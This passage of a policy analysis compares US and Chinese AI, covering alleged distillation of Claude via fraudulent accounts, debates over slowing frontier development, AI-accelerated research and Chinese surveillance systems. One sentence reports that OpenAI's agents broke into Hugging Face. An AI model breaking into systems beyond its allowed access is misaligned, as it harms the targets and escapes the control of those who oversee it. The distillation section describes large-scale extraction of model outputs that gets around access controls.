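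Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation lets a developer reach broadly similar abilities with several times less compute. At the recent growth rate of chip sales, the sevenfold gap in compute equals about 25 months. A threefold reduction in the compute needed would shrink that gap to 11 months, and a fivefold reduction would shrink it to four. This estimate is crude because compute doesn't turn into capability at a fixed rate. Distillation could be big enough to explain most of the difference between China's compute and its results, but it is harder to establish whether it does.

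### What the accusations rest on

Anthropic doesn't sell its Claude models in China. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In June, the company made a similar accusation against Alibaba, involving almost 25,000 accounts in just over six weeks. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank, compiles these figures.

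| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | Software engineering, long tasks |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Programming, use of software tools |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Programming, operating a computer, vision |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers |

Anthropic says it traced some of the accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. DeepSeek asked Anthropic's models to write out the reasoning behind finished answers. It also asked for harmless replacements for politically sensitive queries, probably to train its own models to steer users away from censored subjects. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within a day, so it must have thought the latest outputs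 were worth having.

These are still one competitor's allegations, and SCSP notes that nobody has independently verified the counts. Anthropic also supports chip export controls and cites the campaigns to argue that China's progress doesn't show the controls have failed.

The volume of data is large enough to matter. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens, or about 7,700 per exchange, while distilling R1 took about 4 billion. But the number of exchanges is a poor guide to who has the best models. MiniMax had nearly 90 times as many as DeepSeek, whose V4 Pro was the best Chinese model CAISI had tested by the spring. DeepSeek may have relied more on another teacher model. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions to collect outputs.

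Reuters examined the Chinese side by reviewing more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. In one project from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them, and ended up with 10,750 bilingual examples for training a Qwen model. In another, from February 2026, the university and Meituan used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents, then trained a smaller model to organise such teams.

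The review is good evidence that distillation has spread from universities into ordinary industry, but much weaker evidence about the frontier. GPT-4o was almost two years old when the Meituan paper came out, and most of the projects Reuters describes were about making small, cheap models. Chinese government documents encourage distilling such models to get AI into factories, but they don't tell companies to use American models as teachers. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use* cites a ranking that put Qwen-Max, GLM-4-Plus and DeepSeek-V3 among the most heavily distilled models. That ranking is also dated, because Chinese developers have replaced all three several times.

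In July, US officials extended the accusations to Kimi K3. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions, saying officials were finding watermarks from American models in many Chinese ones. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said Moonshot had built a platform to copy Anthropic's Fable. Moonshot may well have done so, but Anthropic released Fable 5 only 37 days before Moonshot announced Kimi K3, so Fable's outputs could have improved the last stages of training but can't have contributed much to the main training run.

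SCSP itself cautions that benchmark scores can't show how much of a Chinese model's skill comes from Chinese engineering and how much is copied from American models. By its reading of Epoch's data, the gap between the two countries fell from about 26 ECI points in September 2023 to three in January 2025, then grew to nine by November, even though distillation was spreading through Chinese industry.

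### What Chinese developers did themselves

Ryan Fedasiuk, who argued in July that China had caught up, writes in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (2026) that copying American models through distillation explains less of China's progress than many in Washington would like to believe. He attributes R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning. He also considers Moonshot's agent swarms to be homegrown; these are systems in which many copies of a model divide up a job. He thinks stopping distillation would slow Chinese progress but not end it.

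GRPO, DeepSeek's change to reinforcement learning, is an example of an advance that no amount of text from Claude would have contained. The model answers the same problem several times, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. The usual method needed a second large model to estimate how good an average answer would be. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves the compute the second model would have used.

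The White House said in a memorandum of 23 April that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original" but can look comparable on select benchmarks. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this had been true a few months earlier but no longer always was, and cited the hacking ability of Z.ai's GLM-5.1. CAISI's private programming test gives the memorandum some support, because DeepSeek V4 Pro did far worse on it than its public scores suggested. But a model trained too closely on public tests would show the same weakness, whether or not it was distilled from an American model.

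Chinese commentators are more interested in the motive. An article from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the memorandum as an attempt to keep access to frontier AI aligned with American interests. Chinese regulators told US officials in Chengdu in July that distillation was a standard technique. They were open to acting against theft of intellectual property but promised nothing specific.

*US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) points out that American companies also borrow from Chinese ones. Cursor uses Moonshot's Kimi, for example, and any American laboratory can read DeepSeek's papers and adopt GRPO. The dependence isn't symmetrical, however. American companies mostly use finished Chinese models to make cheaper products, which Moonshot and DeepSeek invite them to do by publishing the weights. If every Chinese model disappeared, Cursor would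 have a problem, but the most advanced American models would hardly be affected.

Countermeasures can probably reduce distillation but not end it. Anthropic looks for suspicious patterns of use, shares its findings with other developers and cloud companies, checks some kinds of account more strictly, and is working on ways to make outputs less useful as training data. Fedasiuk considers a ban on distillation itself unenforceable, because any customer can turn the answers it has paid for into training data. He would instead sanction companies for industrial-scale fraud. *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* treats distillation as a shortcut to reasoning data and "nothing more, nothing less", so it doubts that even these sanctions would do much to keep China behind.

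### If American companies slowed down

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, several technology leaders, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman, called for "pacing", or deliberately developing frontier AI more slowly than possible. The usual objection is that China would catch up. The current lag doesn't show whether it would, tilmanr and Schaeffer argue, so they divide China's capability by source. Homegrown capability comes from Chinese chips, talent and data. US-derived capability comes from smuggled chips, distillation, espionage, returning researchers, practice tasks bought from American suppliers, and the help Chinese engineers get from American models in their own work.

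A small calculation shows how much the split matters. Suppose both countries gain 14 ECI points a year, China is 7 points behind, and American companies halve their pace. Let s be the share of Chinese progress that depends on American progress. China's gain falls to 14 − 7s points a year and America's to 7, so the gap closes by 7(1 − s) points a year, and

years until China catches up = 1 / (1 − s)

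China catches up in one year if s is zero, two years if s is a half, and five years if s is four-fifths. If s is one, China never catches up, because it slows down exactly as much as the United States. For values between zero and one, the formula probably underestimates the time, because China has less left to learn from American models as it gets close to matching them.

Nobody has measured s, and it isn't the same as the US-derived share. If American research slowed down, smuggled chips would keep working, and engineers who use Claude to write code would still have the current version. China would lose only the sources that depend on new American results, mainly distillation and copied discoveries. So even if half of China's capability came from the United States, its progress could slow by much less than half. tilmanr and Schaeffer focus on distillation because it plausibly has a large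 effect and American companies can do something about it.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States could slow down without falling behind because its main advantage is having roughly nine times as much compute as China, which matters more than its lead of a few months. He estimates that one leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which would let it do research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The American laboratory could use some of that advantage for safety and security and still keep up. He adds that the lead is worth little if China can distil or steal most of it, so time spent securing laboratories would protect it. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, likewise thinks people who fear losing the race misread Beijing's capabilities.

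Parrack's argument depends on the compute advantage lasting through the slowdown, and therefore on export controls. It is stronger for a slowdown of months than for one of several years, because a longer slowdown would give Chinese chipmakers time to expand.

### Is it just easier to come second?

A follower may catch up without copying any outputs, just by knowing that something works. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, because several athletes ran a mile in under four minutes soon after Roger Bannister first did. In one of its examples, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release and with little public information.

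R1 fits this explanation well. OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024 and hid its raw reasoning from users, so nobody could simply collect it. DeepSeek still had R1, a comparable model, four months later. Epoch estimates that R1 took about a tenth of o1's training compute, although its figure for o1 is speculative.

Hacking provides a more recent test, because Anthropic kept Mythos Preview's hacking ability from the public. If Chinese developers relied mainly on copying American models' outputs, they should have fallen unusually far behind in hacking. But Z.ai's GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview's ability after about five months, close to the usual lag. The test is imperfect, because Z.ai could have learned general programming from Fable or hacking from another American model. Still, it suggests that withholding a skill from the public doesn't delay Chinese developers for long.

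Repeating what a rival has done also takes time and work. Epoch points out that even a developer that understood a rival's new method on the day of release would need perhaps three months for a new training run. MiniMax and Z.ai also use far more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if they could copy everything. Kimi K3's lag of four to five months on the ECI leaves very little time for working out what the leader did, so Moonshot probably had much of the work under way before the leader's release.

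Both explanations imply that an American slowdown would slow China too, since distillation needs a model to learn from and a follower that repeats known results needs a leader to produce them. They differ on blocking distillation, which should lengthen the lag by months if China needs the outputs of American models, but barely change it if knowing what works is enough. The evidence from R1 and from hacking favours a smaller effect. The effect may be largest in programming and agent tasks, which three of the four accused companies targeted most.

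### AI that speeds up AI research

American companies now use their best models to build the next ones. If that speeds up their research, the gap could widen even if no one's chip supply changes, because Chinese developers have weaker models and can run fewer copies of them.

The best measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a speed-up of 1.9 times on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the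 current acceleration to AI. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause.

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the rate of AI progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers. Models improve through better methods and more training compute. If methods contribute 60 percent of progress and compute keeps growing as before, methods have to advance 2.7 times as fast to double the total. Finding better methods takes labour and experiments. In Cotra's simple model the two matter equally, so with no extra chips for experiments, labour has to increase about sevenfold (2.7 squared). She raises her estimate to about tenfold because the easy discoveries run out sooner. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelvefold.

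METR's estimate warrants caution because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and because the estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers. Other published measures are less direct. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, but more code doesn't necessarily mean better models. Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI said in September, before METR's assessment, that the published figures weren't strong evidence of an imminent self-sustaining acceleration (Lambert, 2026, *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*).

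If America's pace doubled to 28 ECI points a year while China's stayed at 14, a 7-point gap would grow to 21 points in a year. The backward-looking lag, the time since America was at China's current level, would grow only from six months to nine, because America would have covered those 21 points at its faster pace. The forward-looking lag, the time China would need to reach America's current level, would triple from six months to 18. If America's pace instead rose to 1.4 times its current rate, the two lags would be about eight and 11 months. The usual, backward-looking measure of China's lag would therefore understate the change.

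Nothing like this had shown up in public models by early December. Tang Jie of Z.ai suggested before April that the gap might be widening, but the measured lag shrank in 2026, while Anthropic was speeding up. Chinese developers may be getting a similar boost from their own models, or from American ones they can still use. It is also possible that much of the acceleration is in models that American companies haven't released, which would help their owners' research without giving Chinese developers anything to distil.

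## Is China ahead in surveillance technology?

Surveillance is the part of AI where China has the best claim to lead the world. It could lead in the accuracy of its algorithms, in how widely it uses them, or in how much data its police combine about each person. Chinese face recognition companies dominated American government tests around 2020, but by 2026 they shared the top places with companies from several other countries. China has more cameras than any other country. Its police collect a very wide range of data, especially in the western region of Xinjiang, but have had trouble combining it.

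Most of this technology is older than the language models discussed so far. According to *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, reliable face recognition came from advances in computer vision in the 2010s and was widely sold before the current AI boom. The American chip controls of October 2022 therefore came too late to keep China from developing face recognition.

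### How a camera finds a face in a crowd

Software first finds each face in the video and saves a sharp frame of it. A neural network turns that frame into a template, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers. Developers train the network to produce similar templates for photographs of the same person and dissimilar ones for photographs of different people. The police have already made a gallery of templates from photographs on a watchlist or in an identity-card database. The computer scores how similar the new template is to each one in the gallery and ranks the results.

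In an investigation, an officer looks through the highest-ranked faces, however low their scores. Live identification leaves no time for that, so the system raises an alarm only when a score passes a threshold. NIST (2019), the American standards agency that CAISI belongs to, tests algorithms for both uses. It measures false negatives, when the system misses someone who is in the gallery, and false positives, when it matches someone who isn't. A higher threshold produces fewer false positives but more false negatives.

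A tiny error rate can still produce a lot of false alarms. If f is the chance that two different people match, and the gallery holds N people, then the chance that a passer-by who isn't in the gallery sets off an alarm is

1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

assuming that the comparisons are independent. NIST also tests one-to-one matching, the kind that a passport gate uses to check a traveller against one photograph. Its default there is one false match per million comparisons, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. The table applies that rate to a railway station with 100,000 passengers a day.

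| People on the watchlist | Chance of a false alarm per passenger | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 63% | 63,000 |

If 20 of the 10,000 people on the middle watchlist walk through the station and the cameras recognise all of them, the police get about 1,020 alarms, of which 2 percent are correct.

Large searches therefore need a much stricter threshold. Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* describes a NIST setting that allows false positives in only 0.3 percent of searches. With a gallery of 12 million, that allows only about one false match in 4 billion comparisons. At that setting, the station would still get 300 false alarms a day.

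The best algorithms meet this standard and miss very few people. Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification*, a page on which the company reports its own NIST results, gives miss rates on mugshots with a gallery of 12 million: 0.12 percent for the most accurate algorithm and 0.65 percent for Neurotechnology's. With no threshold, when the right person only had to rank first, Neurotechnology's miss rate fell to 0.13 percent, so about four-fifths of its misses came from the strict threshold.

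Mugshots are easy to match because they are taken from the front in good light. Street cameras film people from above as they move, often with hats or umbrellas, so police systems probably do much worse than the test results suggest.

### Whose algorithms are the most accurate?

Chinese companies did very well in NIST's facial recognition tests a few years ago. In August 2020, according to Biometric Update's *Deep Glint and VisionLabs lead latest NIST biometric facial verification report*, seven of the ten most accurate one-to-one algorithms were Chinese, counting one from the Beijing subsidiary of Japan's Canon. In February 2023, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*, CloudWalk, from Guangzhou, led four of eight categories of one-to-many search and SenseTime, also Chinese, led two. Japan's NEC and France's Idemia led one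 each.

The field is more mixed now. CloudWalk was still among the most accurate in the one-to-one results of March 2026, which covered more than 350 algorithms. Paravision from the United States, Viante from Dubai and Innovatrics from Slovakia were also at the top, and a new algorithm from the American company ROC had the fourth-lowest miss rate on mugshots. In one-to-many search, which matters more for watching crowds, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that it had come first in most of NIST's scenarios. These included searching 12 million mugshots and matching visa photographs to border photographs, a category CloudWalk led in 2023. Companies choose which results to advertise, but a false claim about a public ranking would be easy to expose.

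China may have lost less ground than these rankings suggest. NIST can rank only the algorithms that developers submit, and Chinese companies have less to gain from an American test than they used to. A bill introduced in Congress in 2019 would have barred them from taking part. The Pentagon has put CloudWalk and the camera maker Dahua on its list of Chinese military companies, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition, digital ID firms land on DOD’s list*. A company that sells mainly to Chinese police could stop submitting its algorithms to NIST and still have very good ones.

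Accurate face recognition on good photographs no longer gives any country much of an advantage. Several companies outside China sell algorithms that miss well under 1 percent of faces, and a police force would probably gain more from better-placed cameras than from switching between these algorithms.

### Cameras and police databases

China's lead is clearest in the number of cameras. *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China’s surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, cites analysts who estimate that China has more cameras than the rest of the world combined, or one for every two people in China, which would be about 700 million. Two national programmes account for much of the police network. Skynet, which began in the mid-2000s, concentrated on cities, and Sharp Eyes extended coverage to villages from 2015.

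Many of these cameras probably just record. Searching every face from all of them would also produce more false alarms than police could check. Pudong, a district of Shanghai, had connected at least 290,000 cameras to its management system by 2021. If each camera searched only 1,000 faces a day at NIST's 0.3 percent setting, officers would have 870,000 false alarms to check every day. A force with that many cameras has to search for fewer people, use a stricter threshold and miss more of the people it is looking for, or keep most of the video for review after a crime.

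Pudong's City Brain shows what Chinese officials want from this equipment. Ryan and colleagues pieced together how it works from procurement documents and Chinese news reports. The system tracks 150 "vital signs" of the district, such as emergency calls, visitor numbers in parks and rubbish left in the wrong place. Towns and villages run smaller platforms under it. One town, Zhangjiang, ordered software that would spot illegally parked cars and unlicensed street sellers, sound an alarm when a crowd gathered, and pass such alarms up to the City Brain. Baidu, the Chinese search company, won the contract.

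The same system therefore serves street cleaners and the police. That could make surveillance cheaper to expand, because a city can justify a camera for traffic and then use it for something else. But a Shanghai news outlet reported in 2019 that the City Brain shared only slightly more than 8,000 video channels with the police, less than 3 percent of the 290,000 cameras reported two years later. Shanghai's police also have their own feeds, so they may not need the rest.

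Police can track people effectively when they do manage to combine data from different sources. In 2020, a police newspaper reported that a system in Hangzhou matched a man in the street to a known fugitive and that officers arrested him within 17 minutes. Ryan and colleagues report that during the 2022 protests against Covid-19 lockdowns, police identified and visited people who had covered their faces and never spoken to an officer. Face cameras alone could hardly have identified them, so the police must have used other data, such as phone records.

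The Yang family, farmers in Jiangsu province, have spent 16 years contesting the seizure of their land, and their case shows both the reach of such a system and its gaps. Kang found that the government receives records of the family's train tickets, hotel bookings, purchases, messages and calls, and that more than a dozen cameras surround their house. The Yangs have tried to travel to Beijing about 20 times in recent years, and men have often seized them before they set off. But in February 2023 they reached the national complaints office with a letter, and police didn't take them from their hotel until two days later. In July 2024 Yang's mother got as far as the leadership compound in Beijing. Even with the family under such close surveillance, the system relied partly on constant effort by local police, who put their costs at about $37,000.

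Chinese officials consider the work of combining surveillance data unfinished. The Ministry of Public Security began the Golden Shield project around 2000, partly to merge the separate databases of its police forces. About 25 years later, Ryan and colleagues found that state media and procurement documents still described integration across departments and cities as a problem to solve. This is partly because, as in the rest of Chinese AI policy, Beijing sets a goal and localities compete to meet it. Each city or county buys its own platform from its own supplier, and the platforms don't automatically work together.

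Integration has gone further in some parts of the justice system. Shanghai's 206 System, which the Chinese company iFlyTek developed and the city launched in 2019, combines files from police, prosecutors and courts. It checks whether the evidence in a case is complete, and it uses more than 50 variables, including occupation, assets and credit history, to rate how dangerous a suspect is. Ryan and colleagues think no other country has put AI into legal proceedings at a comparable depth and scale, though others also use it in court. Brazil's courts, for example, have developed or adopted more than 140 AI programs.

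### The Xinjiang platform

Chinese police have combined the most data in Xinjiang, the home of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people. Their main tool there is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, supplied by a subsidiary of a state-owned military contractor. Outsiders know unusually well how it works because Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the phone app that officials use with it, and Cure53, a security company in Berlin, reverse-engineered the app. Human Rights Watch published the findings in *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019).

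The platform draws on cameras, checkpoints, parcel-delivery records, and devices that pick up the unique addresses of nearby phones. Officials add more during home visits, including a person's height, blood type, car colour and political affiliation. The platform links all of this to the person's identity-card number. It then flags behaviour the authorities consider abnormal, such as using a phone registered to someone else, consuming a lot of electricity, or leaving the area without police permission. For each case, it sends an officer an "investigative mission" with details of the person and a form to fill in. Officers also check phones for 51 suspicious tools, including WhatsApp.

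The platform's software seems to have been fairly simple. Human Rights Watch found that much of it consisted of conditional rules, such as one to investigate the driver of a car if the driver is not its registered owner. A programmer could have written such rules decades ago. The platform's power came from its data and from the huge number of people who collected it and acted on the results. Xinjiang had sent 200,000 officials to visit homes since 2014, and Kang reports that the police recruited nearly 100,000 officers and built more than 7,000 outposts. Leaked documents show that the platform flagged 24,412 people as suspicious in a single week of 2017 and that the authorities detained most of them.

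The technology also made serious mistakes. A former police officer who checked people's identity cards found that cameras had often misidentified them. Leaked emails show engineers rushing to fix a bug after the software wrongly classed hundreds of people as high-risk. Officers were still told that "computers cannot lie", according to Nureli Abliz, an engineer who worked for the Xinjiang government and now lives in Germany. "The tech companies told the government their software is perfect," he told the Associated Press. "It's all a myth." The Xinjiang government says it uses the technology against terrorism and crime, respects privacy and doesn't target any ethnic group.

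Mass detention in Xinjiang did not require an accurate system, because the authorities would rather hold many innocent people than miss one suspect. Xinjiang is therefore strong evidence that China has gone further than other countries in using surveillance, but it does little to show that China's technology is better.

The platform also seems not to have been connected to police data from other regions. One menu in the app lets an official record that a missing person "has left Xinjiang", which nobody should have needed to enter by hand if the platform had that data. But Human Rights Watch examined a version of the app from November 2017 and never had access to the central system. Both the rules and the connections may have improved a great deal since then.

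### Language models for police and censors

Language models could help Chinese police make sense of data from many sources, which is the job they find hardest. An officer could ask a question in ordinary Chinese and get an answer drawn from camera records, case files and phone data. Hangzhou said in February 2025 that it had added DeepSeek's R1 to its City Brain. The same month, police in Weiyuan, a county in the poor western province of Gansu, announced that their DeepSeek system could analyse the movements of suspects and vehicles. Many other forces made similar announcements that year.

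These announcements came when DeepSeek was at the height of its fame and officials had good reason to look modern, so they don't show how much the police use the models. Ryan and colleagues judged in December 2025 that generative AI was still at a fairly early stage in city brains and the surveillance networks around them. Prosecutors may be further along. A system in Shanghai recommends sentences, and a prosecutor who wants to depart from its advice, for example by not bringing charges, has to explain why and fill in an approval form. By October 2024, iFlyTek's language model was in use at 89 judicial bodies, 28 of them courts.

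China's months of lag in general-purpose models probably matter little for surveillance. Sorting police records doesn't require the best model, and a police force can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending files to anyone. A more practical obstacle is that DeepSeek and most other commercial models handle Uyghur and Tibetan too poorly to monitor communications in them well, and there is little money in fixing this. The state is therefore paying for models in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, with the stated purpose of monitoring communications in those languages.

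Censorship is a more mature use of AI. Chinese law makes internet companies responsible for what their users post, which has created a market for software that removes banned material. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance developed tools for their own platforms and now sell them to smaller companies. Baidu's models scan text, images, audio and live video, and block what is clearly forbidden. They pass doubtful cases to human reviewers, whose decisions help improve the models. The software can delete a post within seconds.

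It still needs those reviewers, though. Ryan and colleagues read more than 100 job advertisements for censors and found that companies want people who can recognise satire, coded language and sudden changes in what counts as sensitive. A harmless joke can become forbidden overnight, and a model trained on last month's decisions won't flag it. Beijing wants to automate more of the work. In November 2025 the Politburo, the party's top leadership, held a study session on governing the internet that endorsed the use of AI, according to the European Values Center's *China Cyberspace Powered by AI*.

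Social media companies outside China also combine automatic filters with human moderators. But Chinese companies probably lead in applying this method to political speech, since few others have customers who are legally required to buy such a product.

### Who buys Chinese surveillance technology?

If China were ahead in surveillance technology, foreign governments should be buying a lot of it. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, compiled the most detailed record of that trade, covering 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021 with buyers in 136 countries. They began with the 1,300 sources behind a report on AI surveillance by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, and confirmed 313 deals. They then searched the websites and press coverage of every company in those sources, and did the same for 2,878 surveillance companies in a financial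 database. Software extracted the seller, buyer and year of each deal, and research assistants checked every entry.

China was the largest exporter, with 250 deals, or 15 percent of the total. The United States was second, with 215. China sold to 83 of the 100 largest economies, and the United States sold to 57.

A big exporter sells a lot of everything, so the economists also asked whether China sells more surveillance AI than its other exports would lead us to expect. In simplified form, they estimated

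chance of a trade link = β₀ + β₁ × China + β₂ × AI + β₃ × (China and AI) + controls

for each pair of countries and each technology. The comparison technologies included robotics and genomics, and the controls included the size of both economies and the distance between them. The important term is β₃, which measures any extra tendency for China to export surveillance AI in particular. It came out at 0.47, meaning that a link was 47 percentage points more likely than the other terms would predict. The American figure was the second highest, more than 10 points lower.

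The two countries differ more in their customers. The table shows the average number of deals per buying country.

| Type of buyer | Deals with China | Deals with the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Mature democracies | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Weak democracies and autocracies | 2.2 | 0.8 |

Beraja and colleagues found that, after allowing for trade in other technologies, China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to a weak democracy or autocracy than to a mature democracy. The estimate is imprecise, with a range of about 2 to 42 points. American exports showed no such bias.

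Weak democracies and autocracies were 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI in years when political unrest was one standard deviation higher. The effect is only just distinguishable from chance, but it didn't appear in mature democracies or in purchases from the United States. Imports of Chinese weapons followed a similar pattern, which suggests that governments facing protests buy surveillance systems as part of a wider crackdown.

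One of the 21 autocracies and weak democracies that bought a lot of AI in years of high unrest later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that bought little. These are too few cases to show that the purchases kept anyone in power, because a gap at least that large in that direction would arise about one time in nine even if the purchases had no effect.

The record also has gaps. It includes only announced deals, and the contract value is known for only about 5 percent of them. American companies might be reluctant to announce sales to dictators, although the main results hold when the United States is left out of the comparison. The data end in 2021, before police began buying language models. Sales also don't prove quality, since Chinese systems could be popular because they are cheap, because Beijing subsidises them, or because their makers already supply a large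 police market at home. Three of the 23 American companies in the data (IBM, Microsoft and Google) have announced limits on what they will sell and to whom, but China's bias towards autocracies was visible before the first of those policies in 2018.

### How much of the system is American?

The strongest objection to the claim that China's lead is home-grown is Kang's finding that American technology made up nearly every part of China's surveillance apparatus. Kang drew on tens of thousands of leaked emails and more than 100 interviews. "Everything was built on American tech," said Valentin Weber of the German Council on Foreign Relations, who has studied the subject. "China's capability was close to zero."

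IBM's part is the best documented. Classified Chinese blueprints show that in 2009 it worked with Huadi, a state-owned defence contractor, on the second phase of the Golden Shield, which included software to predict threats. In 2011 IBM bought i2, a program that helps police find connections between people, and licensed Landasoft, a Shanghai company, to sell it to Chinese police forces. Landasoft later released its own product, and the software behind the Xinjiang platform came from Landasoft. "The platform is developed based on i2," a Landasoft manager wrote in an email. IBM says it cut ties with Landasoft in 2014, has banned sales to police in Xinjiang and Tibet since 2015, and followed all American laws.

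Oracle and Microsoft supplied databases and servers, and Nvidia and Intel helped China's three largest surveillance companies add AI to their cameras until American sanctions stopped them. Chinese firms also used Nvidia chips to train systems that recognise people by their walk. Most of the companies that replied to the Associated Press said they had obeyed export laws, and Nvidia said it doesn't work with Chinese police. The idea of collecting data to anticipate crime also came partly from abroad. In 2003 the ministry adopted its model of "intelligence-led policing" from British police, who had developed it in the 1990s.

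China could be ahead today even though its surveillance system has foreign origins. Sales by American companies fell sharply from 2019, after the detentions in Xinjiang led to sanctions, and Chinese companies have since extended the system and replaced some of its parts. Cameras and face recognition were the easiest to replace, because China already had world-class makers of both. Chips and old databases have been harder to replace. Procurement records from 2025 show that Nvidia and Intel chips were still critical to police systems, and that police forces were still paying to maintain equipment and software from IBM, Dell, Oracle and Microsoft.

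## Does state support speed up Chinese AI?

State support has probably sped up Chinese AI overall, but it has done more for face recognition, chips and robots than for frontier models. The government can give companies data, invest in them, subsidise their computing, or create demand for their products. The evidence that such support helps is strongest for data.

### Police data

A company that builds a face recognition system for a Chinese police force can train its algorithms on the force's images, then reuse the algorithms in commercial products, such as software that tracks shoppers through a store. A 2018 contract with a city police department in Heilongjiang province called for a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million images. But police work could also hold a company back, because engineers who are busy with a police system can't work on commercial products.

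Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, measured which effect is larger. They identified 7,837 Chinese face recognition companies and searched nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for their names. They counted each company's products using an official register in which Chinese companies must record new software and major upgrades. They labelled 13,000 products by hand, then used a neural network to sort the products into commercial, government and general ones.

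Companies that win police contracts may simply be better than those that don't, and a contract also brings money and connections. The economists therefore compared companies whose first police contracts gave access to different amounts of data. They called a contract data-rich if the police force was in a prefecture (roughly, a city and its surroundings) with more new surveillance cameras per person than the median, and data-scarce if it had fewer. In simplified form, they estimated

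products = company effect + period effect + β₂ × after + β₁ × (after and data-rich)

where "after" means after the company's first police contract. β₂ is the change that follows a data-scarce contract, and β₁ is the extra change that follows a data-rich one. β₁ measures the effect of the data as long as the two kinds of contract don't differ in some other way that matters.

After three years, companies with data-rich contracts had released 1.9 more commercial products than companies with data-scarce contracts, with a 95 percent range of about 0.8 to 2.9. That was 20 percent of what they had produced before the contract. They had also released 2.9 more government products, a 52 percent increase, so the police work didn't crowd out the commercial work. Even data-scarce contracts were followed by 5.8 extra commercial products, but some of that may be because growing companies win contracts.

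The companies with data-rich contracts were older and had nearly twice as much capital as the others, but the two groups' output had followed similar trends before the contracts. The result also held when the economists controlled for each company's age, funding and earlier software, and when they excluded contracts from Beijing and Shanghai or from a company's home province.

The study has two main weaknesses. The economists couldn't see what footage each company received, so they inferred it from the number of cameras. They also compared companies with one another, which can't show how much the whole industry grew. Some of the extra products may have taken customers from companies without police data, and Beraja and colleagues note that favouring certain companies could discourage new ones. The study is still strong evidence that state data helped some companies innovate.

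The finding mostly doesn't carry over to language models. They learn from text and code, much of which any company can collect. Chinese developers seem to most want step-by-step reasoning and examples of long programming tasks, which is why so many of them allegedly turned to Claude. The police don't have that data, and their street video is little use for training language models. State records could help with specialised models for courts or hospitals, but robotics is a closer parallel. Local governments have helped set up laboratories where people operate robots by hand to record training data, according to Chan (2026). Robot developers can't download this data from the internet, so the state may again be supplying something companies would struggle to get on their own.

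### Guidance funds

A government guidance fund is a state fund that buys stakes in young companies in the hope that some will grow, much as a venture capital firm does. A government agency usually runs the fund and can veto investments. The money comes from taxes, land sales, and state-owned companies and banks. Beijing introduced the funds in 2005, according to *The Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China* (Wei, Ang and Jia). *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China* (Cheng, Xu and Yang, 2026) dates their rapid growth from 2014.

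The funds' investments are hard to trace because nearly three-quarters of the money passes through other funds first. Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, followed the money through up to four layers of ownership. They found 1,863 state funds with $912 billion, of which $184 billion went to 9,623 AI companies between 2000 and 2023. They classed a company as AI if its registration mentioned terms such as machine learning, robotics or big data, so most of the 9,623 were probably very different from DeepSeek.

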